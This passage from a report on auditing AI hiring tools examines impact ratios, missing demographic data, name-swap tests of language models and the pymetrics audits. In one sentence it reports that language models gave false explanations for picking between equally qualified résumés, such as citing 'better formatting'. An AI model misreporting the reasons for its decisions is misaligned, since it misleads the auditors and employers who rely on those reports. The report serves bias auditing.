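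They also looked at real scores from a recruitment company. It had trained ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as the cut-off. After dropping incomplete records, the researchers had 77,460 candidates. They compared the ratios at the median with those at the company's cut-off, for sex and for ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons in all. In four of them, one method put a group below 0.8 and the other did not. These were the groups concerned:

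| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.879 | 0.775 |

Using the median instead of the real cut-off changed whether a group fell below 0.8 in four of the 20 comparisons. In three of them, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median, though the difference was tiny for model 1. In the fourth, for model 2, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median. These results probably overstate how well the median works, because a cut-off of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 is likely to be much closer to the median than the cut-off of an employer who takes the top tenth.

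Coarse scores cause another problem, because many people can score exactly the median and the result depends on whether they are counted. Suppose a tool awards one to five stars and the median is three. In group A, 35% get more than three stars and 40% get exactly three. In group B, 25% get more than three and 45% get exactly three. The city's rule counts only people above the median, which gives a ratio of 25/35, or 0.71. Filippi and colleagues write the formula as "at or above", which would give 70/75, or 0.93. An auditor who misread the rule this way could report a reassuring result instead of a worrying one.

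### Other ways to compare scores

The most direct improvement is to use the employer's own cut-off. Filippi and colleagues recommend this where the cut-off is known, and some auditors already do something similar. DCI Consulting Group audited HireVue tools that sorted applicants for one analyst job at the retailer Burlington into three tiers. It reported results for the top tier against the other two, and for the top two against the bottom one, so readers can see whether the gap between groups grows as the standard rises.

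When nobody knows the cut-off, the auditor can calculate the impact ratio at every possible one and summarise the results. Filippi and colleagues propose two summary measures: AucDI, the average ratio across all cut-offs, and PfDI, the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under model 3, AucDI was 0.74 and PfDI was 0.33, so the model would have met the four-fifths rule at only a third of cut-offs. For candidates of two or more races, AucDI was 0.83 and PfDI was 0.65. Their average ratio was therefore above 0.8, but their ratio at the company's real cut-off was below it.

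That last result shows the weakness of any average, which gives weight to cut-offs that no employer would choose. The formulas let the auditor give more weight to likely cut-offs, but somebody then has to decide which are likely, and a vendor would have an interest in that decision. A graph of the ratio at every cut-off would avoid the weighting problem. The authors work for Holistic AI, one of the most frequent auditors under the New York law. They don't claim that their measures always detect bias, and they recommend reporting several measures together.

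Some tools rank candidates instead of passing or failing them, and a recruiter may read only the first page of the list. Ranking measures therefore give more weight to higher places. A simpler method is to apply the impact ratio to the shortlist. For example, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* compares how often different versions of an application stay among the top candidates, with a target ratio of 0.80.

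Another option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each group below each score, finds the largest gap, and tests whether it could be due to chance. It needs no cut-off and would detect the difference between the two bell curves with the same median. However, it needs a lot of data. If the largest gap is six percentage points, it takes about 1,000 people in each group to reach the usual level of significance. With fewer people, the test is inconclusive and does not show that the tool is fair.

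All these measures compare only outcomes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge that the impact ratio is appealing because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have been good at the job. They note that, for the same reason, equal ratios don't show that the model judged anyone's qualifications accurately.

### Historical data and test data

New York City normally requires historical data. An employer may use test data if there isn't enough historical data for what the rules call a "statistically significant bias audit". In the city's examples, an employer that has used a tool for three years and built up enough records cannot use test data. An employment agency with only six months of records may use test data, or it may rely on data from several users of the tool if it contributes its own.

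The phrase is hard to interpret, because significance is a property of a difference between groups, and an audit of a perfectly fair tool might never find a significant one. A more sensible reading is that there should be enough data to detect a gap large enough to matter. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no specific standard and leaves the judgement to the auditor. It has also set no requirements for test data, saying that it wants to leave room for good practice to develop. The summary must still explain where the data came from.

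Of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data was almost useless. One audit generated applicants' scores with `random.uniform`, a function in the programming language Python that returns a random number from a chosen range. Scores produced this way don't depend on the tool or on anyone's race or sex, so with enough invented applicants the impact ratios will all come out close to 1.00. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

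With better test data, auditors can answer questions that historical records can't settle. They could recruit volunteers to take an assessment, or create pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and run the responses or résumés through the real tool. They would know everything relevant about the people or documents tested. The results still wouldn't show what happens to the employer's real applicants, who may differ from the volunteers.

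Historical data come from real decisions, but they may be old or come from somewhere else. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino saw population breakdowns in published audits that made them suspect the data weren't from New York. They recommend that the city accept only records from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. This would make audits easier to compare but leave less data for each one, so more employers might qualify to use test data. Historical data may also combine records from different employers and jobs, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

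### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Historical data also have gaps, because applicants can decline to give their race or sex and some employers never ask. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits were missing this information for some applicants, and several were missing it for more than half. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%.

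To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratio that each group could have had. Suppose a tool selected 90 of the 200 people known to belong to a group, a rate of 0.45. The group with the highest rate had 0.50, so the reported ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants are unidentified. The two extremes assume that all 50 belong to this group:

- if the tool rejected all 50, the rate is 90 / 250 = 0.36 and the ratio is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72
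- if the tool selected all 50, the rate is 140 / 250 = 0.56 and the ratio is 0.56 / 0.50 = 1.12

The true ratio could therefore be on either side of 0.8. At the upper extreme, this group would have the highest rate, and the other group's ratio would drop to 0.89. For very small groups, the range can cover almost every possible rate. If the tool selected three of five known members, the same 50 unidentified people could put the group's selection rate anywhere from 5% to 96%.

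In the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound under 0.8. This doesn't mean that 70% were really that low, because each lower bound assumes that every unidentified applicant belongs to one group and that the tool rejected them all, while the other groups' rates stay the same. The calculation repeats this assumption for each group using the same people, so the assumptions can't all be true, and Gerchick and colleagues say that even the first is unlikely.

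They also tried a milder assumption, that unidentified applicants belong to the groups in the same proportions as identified applicants. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of identified applicants, it would gain ten of the 50 unidentified ones, and its ratio would lie between 0.86 and 0.95. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound under 0.8 fell from 70% to 28%.

The milder assumption may be too generous. People who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race, in which case the missing applicants would come disproportionately from the groups the audit is meant to protect. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed earlier research on how employers collect this information and concluded that the missing applicants were unlikely to resemble the rest. Still, the 28% figure is more useful for judging how fragile the published results are than the 70% figure,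 which mainly shows how little the audits themselves rule out.

Auditors could narrow the range with information they often already have. They may not know an applicant's race, but the tool's records should show whether it selected that person. Suppose it selected 22 of the 50 unidentified applicants and rejected 28. In the worst case, only the 28 rejected people belong to the group, and the ratio is 0.79. In the best case, only the 22 selected people do, and the ratio is 1.01. The width of the range falls from 0.40 to 0.22 without anyone guessing an applicant's race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for unidentified applicants, which New York doesn't require, along with bounds for every ratio.

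More elaborate methods combine several incomplete sources. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) takes data sets that each hold part of the information, finds every overall pattern consistent with all of them, and calculates the fairness measure for each pattern. This gives a range that is usually much less crude than one that puts all the missing people in one group. New York bars auditors from using inferred demographic data in the required calculations, so a method like this could probably only supplement them.

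The number of people with missing demographic data can change from one year to the next, which can change an audit's result. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that readers need a baseline showing how much an audit's findings ordinarily vary. Without one, they can't tell whether a changed conclusion reflects the missing data or ordinary variation. If a group's ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.84 while the share of applicants who state their race falls from 70% to 50%, the tool may not have improved.

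## Testing whether skills are inferred equally well

A tool can select two groups at the same rate and still be much worse at recognising skill in one of them. Suppose 200 people from each group apply for a job, and in each group 100 have the skill it requires and 100 don't. The tool makes these recommendations:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants recommended | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
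| Unskilled applicants recommended | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All applicants recommended | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The impact ratio is 1.00, so an audit under New York's rules would show no difference between the groups. But the tool misses 10% of the skilled people in group A and 30% of those in group B. This also hurts the employer, because 30 of the 100 people recommended from group B lack the skill, compared with 10 from group A. If the employer hires everyone recommended, managers may later conclude that people from group B are less able, although the two groups were equally skilled when they applied.

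A tool that is equally accurate for both groups can also have a low impact ratio. Suppose only 50 of the 200 applicants in group B are skilled, and the tool recommends 90% of skilled people and 10% of unskilled people in each group. It then recommends 100 people from group A and 60 from group B (45 skilled and 15 unskilled), so group B's impact ratio is 0.60. An auditor who had only the numbers of applicants and recommendations couldn't distinguish this tool from one that underrates group B.

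### Bias and validity

When New York City consulted on its draft rules in 2022, Joseph Abraham, a vice president of the assessment company Talogy, objected that the proposed audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". He argued that nobody can evaluate bias without considering the scores' validity, which is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. He expected the results to be "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading" (*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*).

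Part of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. In a thesis on two commercial selection tools, Hilliard (2025) notes that psychologists distinguish bias from fairness, while machine learning researchers treat them as the same. Psychologists consider a test biased if the same score means different things for different groups. A gap in average scores between groups may or may not be a sign of such bias.

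Talogy's objection is correct, as both examples above show, although the company sells assessments and would benefit from a definition under which a valid test with unequal results isn't biased. The best defence of the city's approach is that an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who is skilled. The ratio is a reasonable first step, but New York doesn't require any further test for bias.

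### Four further tests

An auditor could add four tests, which need very different data:

| Test | What the auditor compares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | How often the tool rejects skilled people, and recommends unskilled people, in each group | A measure of skill for everyone the tool scored |
| Prediction | Whether people with the same score later do the job equally well, whatever their group | Scores and job performance for people the employer hired |
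| Stability | Scores for the same material submitted twice, or in two formats | Sample applications and access to the tool |
| Changed detail | Scores for two applications that differ only in one detail, such as a name | Sample applications, access to the tool and control over what changes |

A trustworthy measure of true skill is the hardest of these to get. An employer has no performance records for the people it rejected, so it can't tell how many of them would have been good at the job. If everyone it hired scored at least 0.60, it also can't tell from its records whether a score of 0.57 means the same thing for men and women. Even for people it hired, the usual measure is a manager's rating, which may reflect the manager's bias. The employer could give a realistic work task to a random sample of applicants, whatever their scores, and ask assessors to mark it without knowing whose work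 it was. That would be expensive, and most applicants wouldn't want another test.

Researchers often use earlier human decisions instead. Staff at Eightfold, a vendor of hiring software, did this in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compared several large language models (LLMs) with Eightfold's own matching model. Castleman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) that the Eightfold staff measured accuracy by overlap with candidates employers had already hired. A model can score higher on that measure by copying recruiters' prejudices.

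The last two tests avoid the problem because they don't require the auditor to know who is skilled. For the same reason, passing them is little evidence that a tool measures skill. A tool that gave everyone a score of 0.57 would pass both, because its scores would be stable and wouldn't depend on applicants' names.

An auditor can apply the changed-detail test to a single decision. The invented applicant for the data analyst's job scored 0.57, below the cut-off of 0.60. If the auditor removed the gap in her résumé and the score rose to 0.62, the gap would have lowered her score by 0.05 and kept her from getting an interview. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, automates this test by replacing the features linked to a protected group with those of the favoured group, scoring the person again and flagging any decision that changes. Reviewing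 the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group.

Barach used census and criminal justice data, not hiring records. The method also counts people as harmed if its own procedure changes their result, so the 55% shows that it ranks cases usefully but doesn't independently confirm that those decisions were unfair. It misses any stand-in for group membership that nobody has recognised. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but didn't close the gap, because features Barach had classed as merit were also correlated with group membership.

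### Résumés with a known better candidate

Castleman and colleagues got round the lack of a true measure of skill by writing résumés in pairs, so that they knew which candidate was better. They took 186 job descriptions and created a basic résumé for each that met every stated requirement. They then made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one, two or three required ones. Nine language models had to pick the better candidate in each pair or decline to choose. These are some of the shares they got right:

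| Model | Candidates one qualification apart | Candidates three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |

(The ranges are there because two different models wrote the résumés.)

Most models erred in the great majority of cases by refusing to choose, which a recruiter could then resolve. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its mistakes. An employer that requires a complete ranking would lose the safeguard of refusals, because the model would have to choose.

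The researchers also added names, awards and memberships that signalled race and gender. When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated candidates at similar rates across races and genders. This is close to the error-rate test, and the result is reassuring for the groups covered, Black and white men and women.

The results were less even when the candidates were equally qualified and the models should have declined to choose. With explicit signals, such as an award from a professional association for one group, the models picked white men in 14% of cases and other candidates in an average of 24%. The explanations they generated were sometimes false, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's explanation of its decision.

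All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer and larger ones generally did better, so today's models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same pairs. But the pairs were easier to judge than those in real hiring, where one candidate often has more experience and the other a better degree. When the researchers switched to anonymised résumés that real people had posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points.

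A tool can look fair because it is bad at judging skill. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms, first with matched résumés that signalled different races and genders, and then with résumés that didn't suit the job or had extra keywords. Several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased in the first experiment couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant in the second. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". The New York audit that used randomly generated scores is an extreme case of this problem.

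### Changing the name on a résumé

Most audits of language models in hiring use the changed-detail test. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows what this test adds to an impact ratio. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5, using their résumés and transcripts of their video interviews. The model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones when the cut-off was 5, but favoured white applicants when it was 4. The researchers couldn't tell from these results whether the model was biased or the groups had different qualifications.

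They then made eight copies of each application, with names and pronouns suggesting a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. The qualifications were now identical. Across eight models, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than white applicants.

A much larger test suggests that the direction of bias has changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The models had to decide whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most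 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it appears, because only one of the models dates from before 2024. The gaps also come from a minority of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it favored the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The models received only the employer, job title, location and date of each vacancy, so they had no list of required skills to compare with the profile. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how models respond to names, but weak evidence of how well they judge skill.

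*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 roles, so the models had qualifications to assess. It varied names associated with race and ethnicity, as well as Indian surnames associated with caste, and found little or no bias in any of the models. However, when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly changed its choice. An auditor who always put the white applicant's résumé first could easily mistake this effect for racial bias, or fail to notice real bias that it cancelled out.

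An auditor also has to watch for other things that change along with the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate each candidate's salary and told them to act either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899.

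But the men's résumés also contained words such as "technical" and the women's words such as "understanding". When the researchers used identical descriptions for 300 résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it explained about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest. Whether to count the descriptions as bias depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. They contain no information about the work the candidates had done, and men and women may really describe themselves differently, but a test that changes only names wouldn't detect their effect.

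These studies don't agree on who benefits, partly because they measure different things. A model could select more women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them. Results also depend on how the task is worded. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive language in a job advertisement lowered six models' scores for women, and that more cooperative language partly reversed this. The main cause was an explicit statement of the candidate's group, which most real résumés don't contain. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An auditor should therefore test the employer's own prompt, job description and output,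 because a result for the underlying model may not apply to the employer's system.

Even a well-designed name test can miss discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone. It would pass the test but could still penalise a career gap, or membership of an organisation that most members join because of their background.

### Identical evidence with different scores

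Some tools change their scores when nothing relevant to the job has changed. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of damage caused when software extracts text from a document. An automatic check removed versions that had altered the facts.

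Six fairly small open models then scored each résumé separately. Depending on the model, changing the presentation altered the results of 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its comparisons changed with the presentation. Some of these changes were from a tie to a slight preference, which is less serious than putting the weaker candidate first.

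Chen and Xiao found that damaged layout changed 47.2% of comparisons for one model. They didn't compare demographic groups, but their results could matter for an audit because presentation may differ between groups. Applicants writing in a second language may have less polished prose, and people who can't afford a résumé service may use templates that software reads badly.

The campaign group Privacy International found similar problems in commercial products. In early 2026 it tested Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that score how well applicants match a job. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Ten copies of the same test candidate then applied, one to each listing, and afterwards all ten applied to a single listing.

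Privacy International reported in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) that both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. The group had set the platform to reject scores below 6 and offer interviews for scores from 6 to 9, so even a small change near 6 could change the outcome. Both platforms also favoured CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement, even though these left out the names of employers and universities.

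Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluations of qualitative material may vary somewhat, and that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It added that it couldn't comment conclusively without the test data. The comparison with human reviewers is fair, but when an employer sets an automatic threshold, no second reviewer has the chance to disagree.

The investigation used the real CVs of two members of staff, so it can't show whether scores vary more for some groups than for others. An auditor could find out by submitting each of several hundred applications more than once and comparing how much the scores vary in each group. Random error also tends to bring groups' selection rates closer together, so an unreliable tool may have a better impact ratio than a reliable one.

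### Inferring personality

The most detailed stability test concerns personality. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer traits such as dominance and steadiness from a résumé or social media profile. They recruited 94 people, most of whom supplied both a résumé and a LinkedIn profile, and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021.

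The researchers looked at two kinds of stability. The first was whether people stayed in roughly the same order, for which they required a correlation of at least 0.90 between two sets of scores. The second was whether scores generally moved up or down. If every applicant's score rose by a point when the résumé was a PDF, the order would be unchanged, but an employer comparing PDFs with other files would favour whoever had sent a PDF. A tool failed if even one trait was unstable in either way:

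| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same résumé twice in a row) | Stable | Stable |
| File format of the résumé | Unstable | Stable |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | Unstable |
| Résumé replaced by LinkedIn profile | Unstable | Unstable |
| LinkedIn profile scored again seven to ten months later | Unstable | Unstable |

Some of Humantic AI's instability arose because the system permanently connected an email address to a LinkedIn profile when a résumé contained both. When the researchers later submitted a document containing only the email address, the system returned the same personality scores. In one case, it connected a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

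Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid testing instrument because each gave substantially different scores for the same person's résumé and LinkedIn profile. The two sets of scores can't both be accurate, so the researchers could reach this conclusion without knowing anyone's true personality. Only about three participants (3%) were Black, too few to show whether the scores were less stable for Black applicants. Both companies may have changed their products since 2021.

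Even a stable and accurate score may measure an ability the job doesn't require. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, an assessment that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The complaint alleges that Emotify closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. If so, Emotify could be measuring a real difference between applicants, and an auditor would need to check whether that difference matters for the job. Four years earlier, Criteria had asked New York City to exempt tests with a clear prior reason for what they measure, and said research showed that its own assessments predicted job performance. An auditor would need such evidence for each type of job, because reading faces could matter for a counsellor but be irrelevant for an accountant.

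### Speech and video

Software that scores a spoken interview usually works from a transcript. The standard measure of transcription errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. If a transcript of a 200-word answer has 10 errors, the rate is 5%. Errors matter most when they affect evidence of skill, such as the name of a programming language.

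An auditor could compare transcription error rates by accent, dialect and disability, using hand-transcribed recordings. The auditor could also run the scoring software on both the automatic transcript and the corrected one. The applicant's answer would be the same, so any difference in score would come from the transcription. This changed-detail test can detect a problem that a name test can't. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the names in their teaching applications, every version of an applicant's interview had the same transcript, including any mistakes.

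New York's rules don't require either step. Even with a perfect transcript, a system could still treat applicants differently because of their dialect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people whose text was in African American English. The score may also have little to do with what the applicant said. Rhea and colleagues mention an automated phone interview that gave high marks for English to candidates who were speaking German or Chinese.

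A complaint filed in March 2025 shows how these problems could affect one person. D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman, applied for promotion to seasonal manager at Intuit, a financial software company that used a HireVue video interview. The legal advocacy group Public Justice, the ACLU and others filed the complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division, alleging that D.K. was denied the promotion because of her disability and race (Public Justice, 2025).

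The ACLU (2025) says D.K. has a deaf accent that HireVue's system was unlikely to recognise accurately. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that some spoken instructions also had no subtitles. The National Law Review's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) reports the complaint's claim that D.K. asked for captions written by a person and was refused.

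These are allegations and don't establish how accurate the system was for Deaf people in general. But the case includes evidence of skill from outside the tool, which auditors rarely have. D.K. had worked for Intuit for several years, and the complaint says she had received annual bonuses and praise for her communication. For internal promotions, an auditor could compare scores with records like these for many employees.

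### Matching skills to jobs

The résumé studies mostly test a final score, choice or salary. To produce these, a tool must recognise the skills in an application and then match them with the job. It might overlook a skill that women tend to describe in different words, or recognise it but give it too little weight, and the final score alone can't show which happened. Roy and colleagues asked models to assess each qualification separately, but they measured the effect of names on overall scores and shortlist recommendations.

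An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shows why real records may not reveal whether skills are inferred equally well across groups. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Agency staff chose search terms, the commercial platform TalentClue returned matching profiles, and staff shortlisted candidates from these.

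Men and women had similar results overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, although there were only 285 of them. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

The data contained no information about candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, so the audit couldn't establish whether TalentClue had matched equally skilled people equally well. TalentClue also kept its matching method private, and the agency kept no record of the search terms or the profiles the platform left out. A direct test would need all of this information. The auditor could ask experts to list the skills in a sample of profiles, check what share of those skills the platform found for each group, and then run the same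 searches to see which qualified people it failed to return.

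## Pooled and job-by-job results in the pymetrics studies

The gap between men and women in Barcelona appeared only when the results were split by salary. Splitting the results matters even more for a vendor that screens applicants for many employers. The best evidence comes from three groups of researchers who used the four-fifths rule to examine pymetrics' models. University auditors concluded in 2020 that the company's safeguards worked, and its own staff later reported average ratios well above 0.8 for real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then obtained far more of the company's records and calculated the ratios separately for each job. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs they could test.

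### From games to a recommendation

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games that have no winners or losers. The games are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Software turns each applicant's play into numbers, and a model compares these with the play of people who already do the job.

The company builds the model in four steps:

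1. The client chooses at least 50 current employees who do the job well, and they play the games.
2. The company trains a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players in its database.
3. It tests the model on a third set of players, usually more than 10,000, with equal proportions from each racial and sex group. If the lowest group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, staff look for a different combination of game measurements. If they can't find one that passes, they don't release a model.
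4. Applicants play the games, and the model gives each a score between 0 and 1. It recommends those who score above 0.5.

The score therefore measures how much an applicant plays like the employer's successful staff. If most of those staff come from one group, the model could learn habits of play that are common in that group but unrelated to the job. The third step is meant to prevent this. In a brochure, pymetrics (2023) says, "we proactively debias each of our algorithms".

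On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position. Employers received about 2,400 applications per position, so they were unlikely to look at the rest.

### The outside audit of the code

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined whether pymetrics' software carried out the fairness test the company described. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, where the auditors worked. It gave them source code, internal manuals and the working files from seven finished client projects, with the full data for one. Pymetrics had chosen five of the seven at random. The sample was small, since the company had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020.

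The contract allowed the auditors to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted copy of the final report, which the auditors wrote alone. Four of the later paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

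The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and didn't use race or sex to train the models. They also acted as a dishonest client and supplied manipulated data about current employees, but they couldn't produce a biased model that the software failed to flag.

The one weakness the auditors found in the process was that the software did not stop staff from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

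The auditors also checked the effect of skipped games. The company replaced each missing value with the median for all players, and some groups had more missing values than others. When the auditors filled in the missing values in the test data by several other methods, the model still met the four-fifths rule, even with a cut-off that only about the top fifth would pass.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to the limits they had set out. They tested models on the company's reference players, before the models were used on any real applicants. By agreement, they did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use, or whether the games measured anything relevant to a job.

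### The company's own averages

The company's researchers did examine real applicants, about 400,000 people scored by 60 models built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, both compared with white applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men. People who used versions of the games adapted for colour-blindness, dyslexia or ADHD did at least as well on average as those who didn't. All the researchers were current or former pymetrics employees, and they reported no outside funding. They concluded that building a model to limit disparate impact works in practice.

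The researchers calculated a ratio for each model but published only averages, overall and by type of job, with a measure of how much the ratios varied. For Black applicants, the standard deviation was 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve with an average of 0.93, about a tenth of the models, or five of the 52 in that comparison, would be below 0.8 and fail the four-fifths rule. This estimate is rough because the researchers gave more weight to models with more minority applicants, and some of the variation would be due to chance, but several models could fail the rule even with an average of 0.93.

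Publishing the number of failures would have been easy. *Gender equity in hiring*, a study of another personality-based algorithm, reports it for 208 models. Women had the lower selection rate in 124 of them, where the ratio averaged 0.91 and was below 0.8 in eight. Men had the lower rate in the other 84, and the ratio was below 0.8 in three.

### How pooling can hide a gap, or create one

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each:

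| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Lower impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 (Black) | 2.5 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.91 (white) | 0.7 |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 97 of 200 | 0.88 (Black) | 1.3 |

In job A, the ratio is below 0.8 and z is above 1.96, so there is adverse impact against Black applicants. The pooled figures show no adverse impact, because the small advantage for Black applicants in job B offsets much of the gap. But that advantage doesn't help someone who applied only for job A, and 84% of applicants in the pymetrics data applied for only one position.

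Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose 80% of each group advances for job C and 20% of each group advances for job D. If 150 white and 50 Black people apply for job C, and 50 white and 150 Black people apply for job D, the pooled selection rates are 65% for white applicants and 35% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.54, even though the two groups advance at the same rate within each job. An employer in that position would have good reason to want its results separated by job.

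### The results for each position

Bommasani and colleagues asked whether real applicants from some groups faced adverse impact when each job was considered separately, and whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. They studied 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not edit or veto the findings.

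They first pooled all the applications and found no ratio below 0.8, in line with the company's own results. Then they tested each position:

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions tested | 877 | 748 | 883 | 772 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 4 (0.46%) | 6 (0.80%) | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) |
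| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 0.82% | 1.56% | 14.74% | 25.87% |

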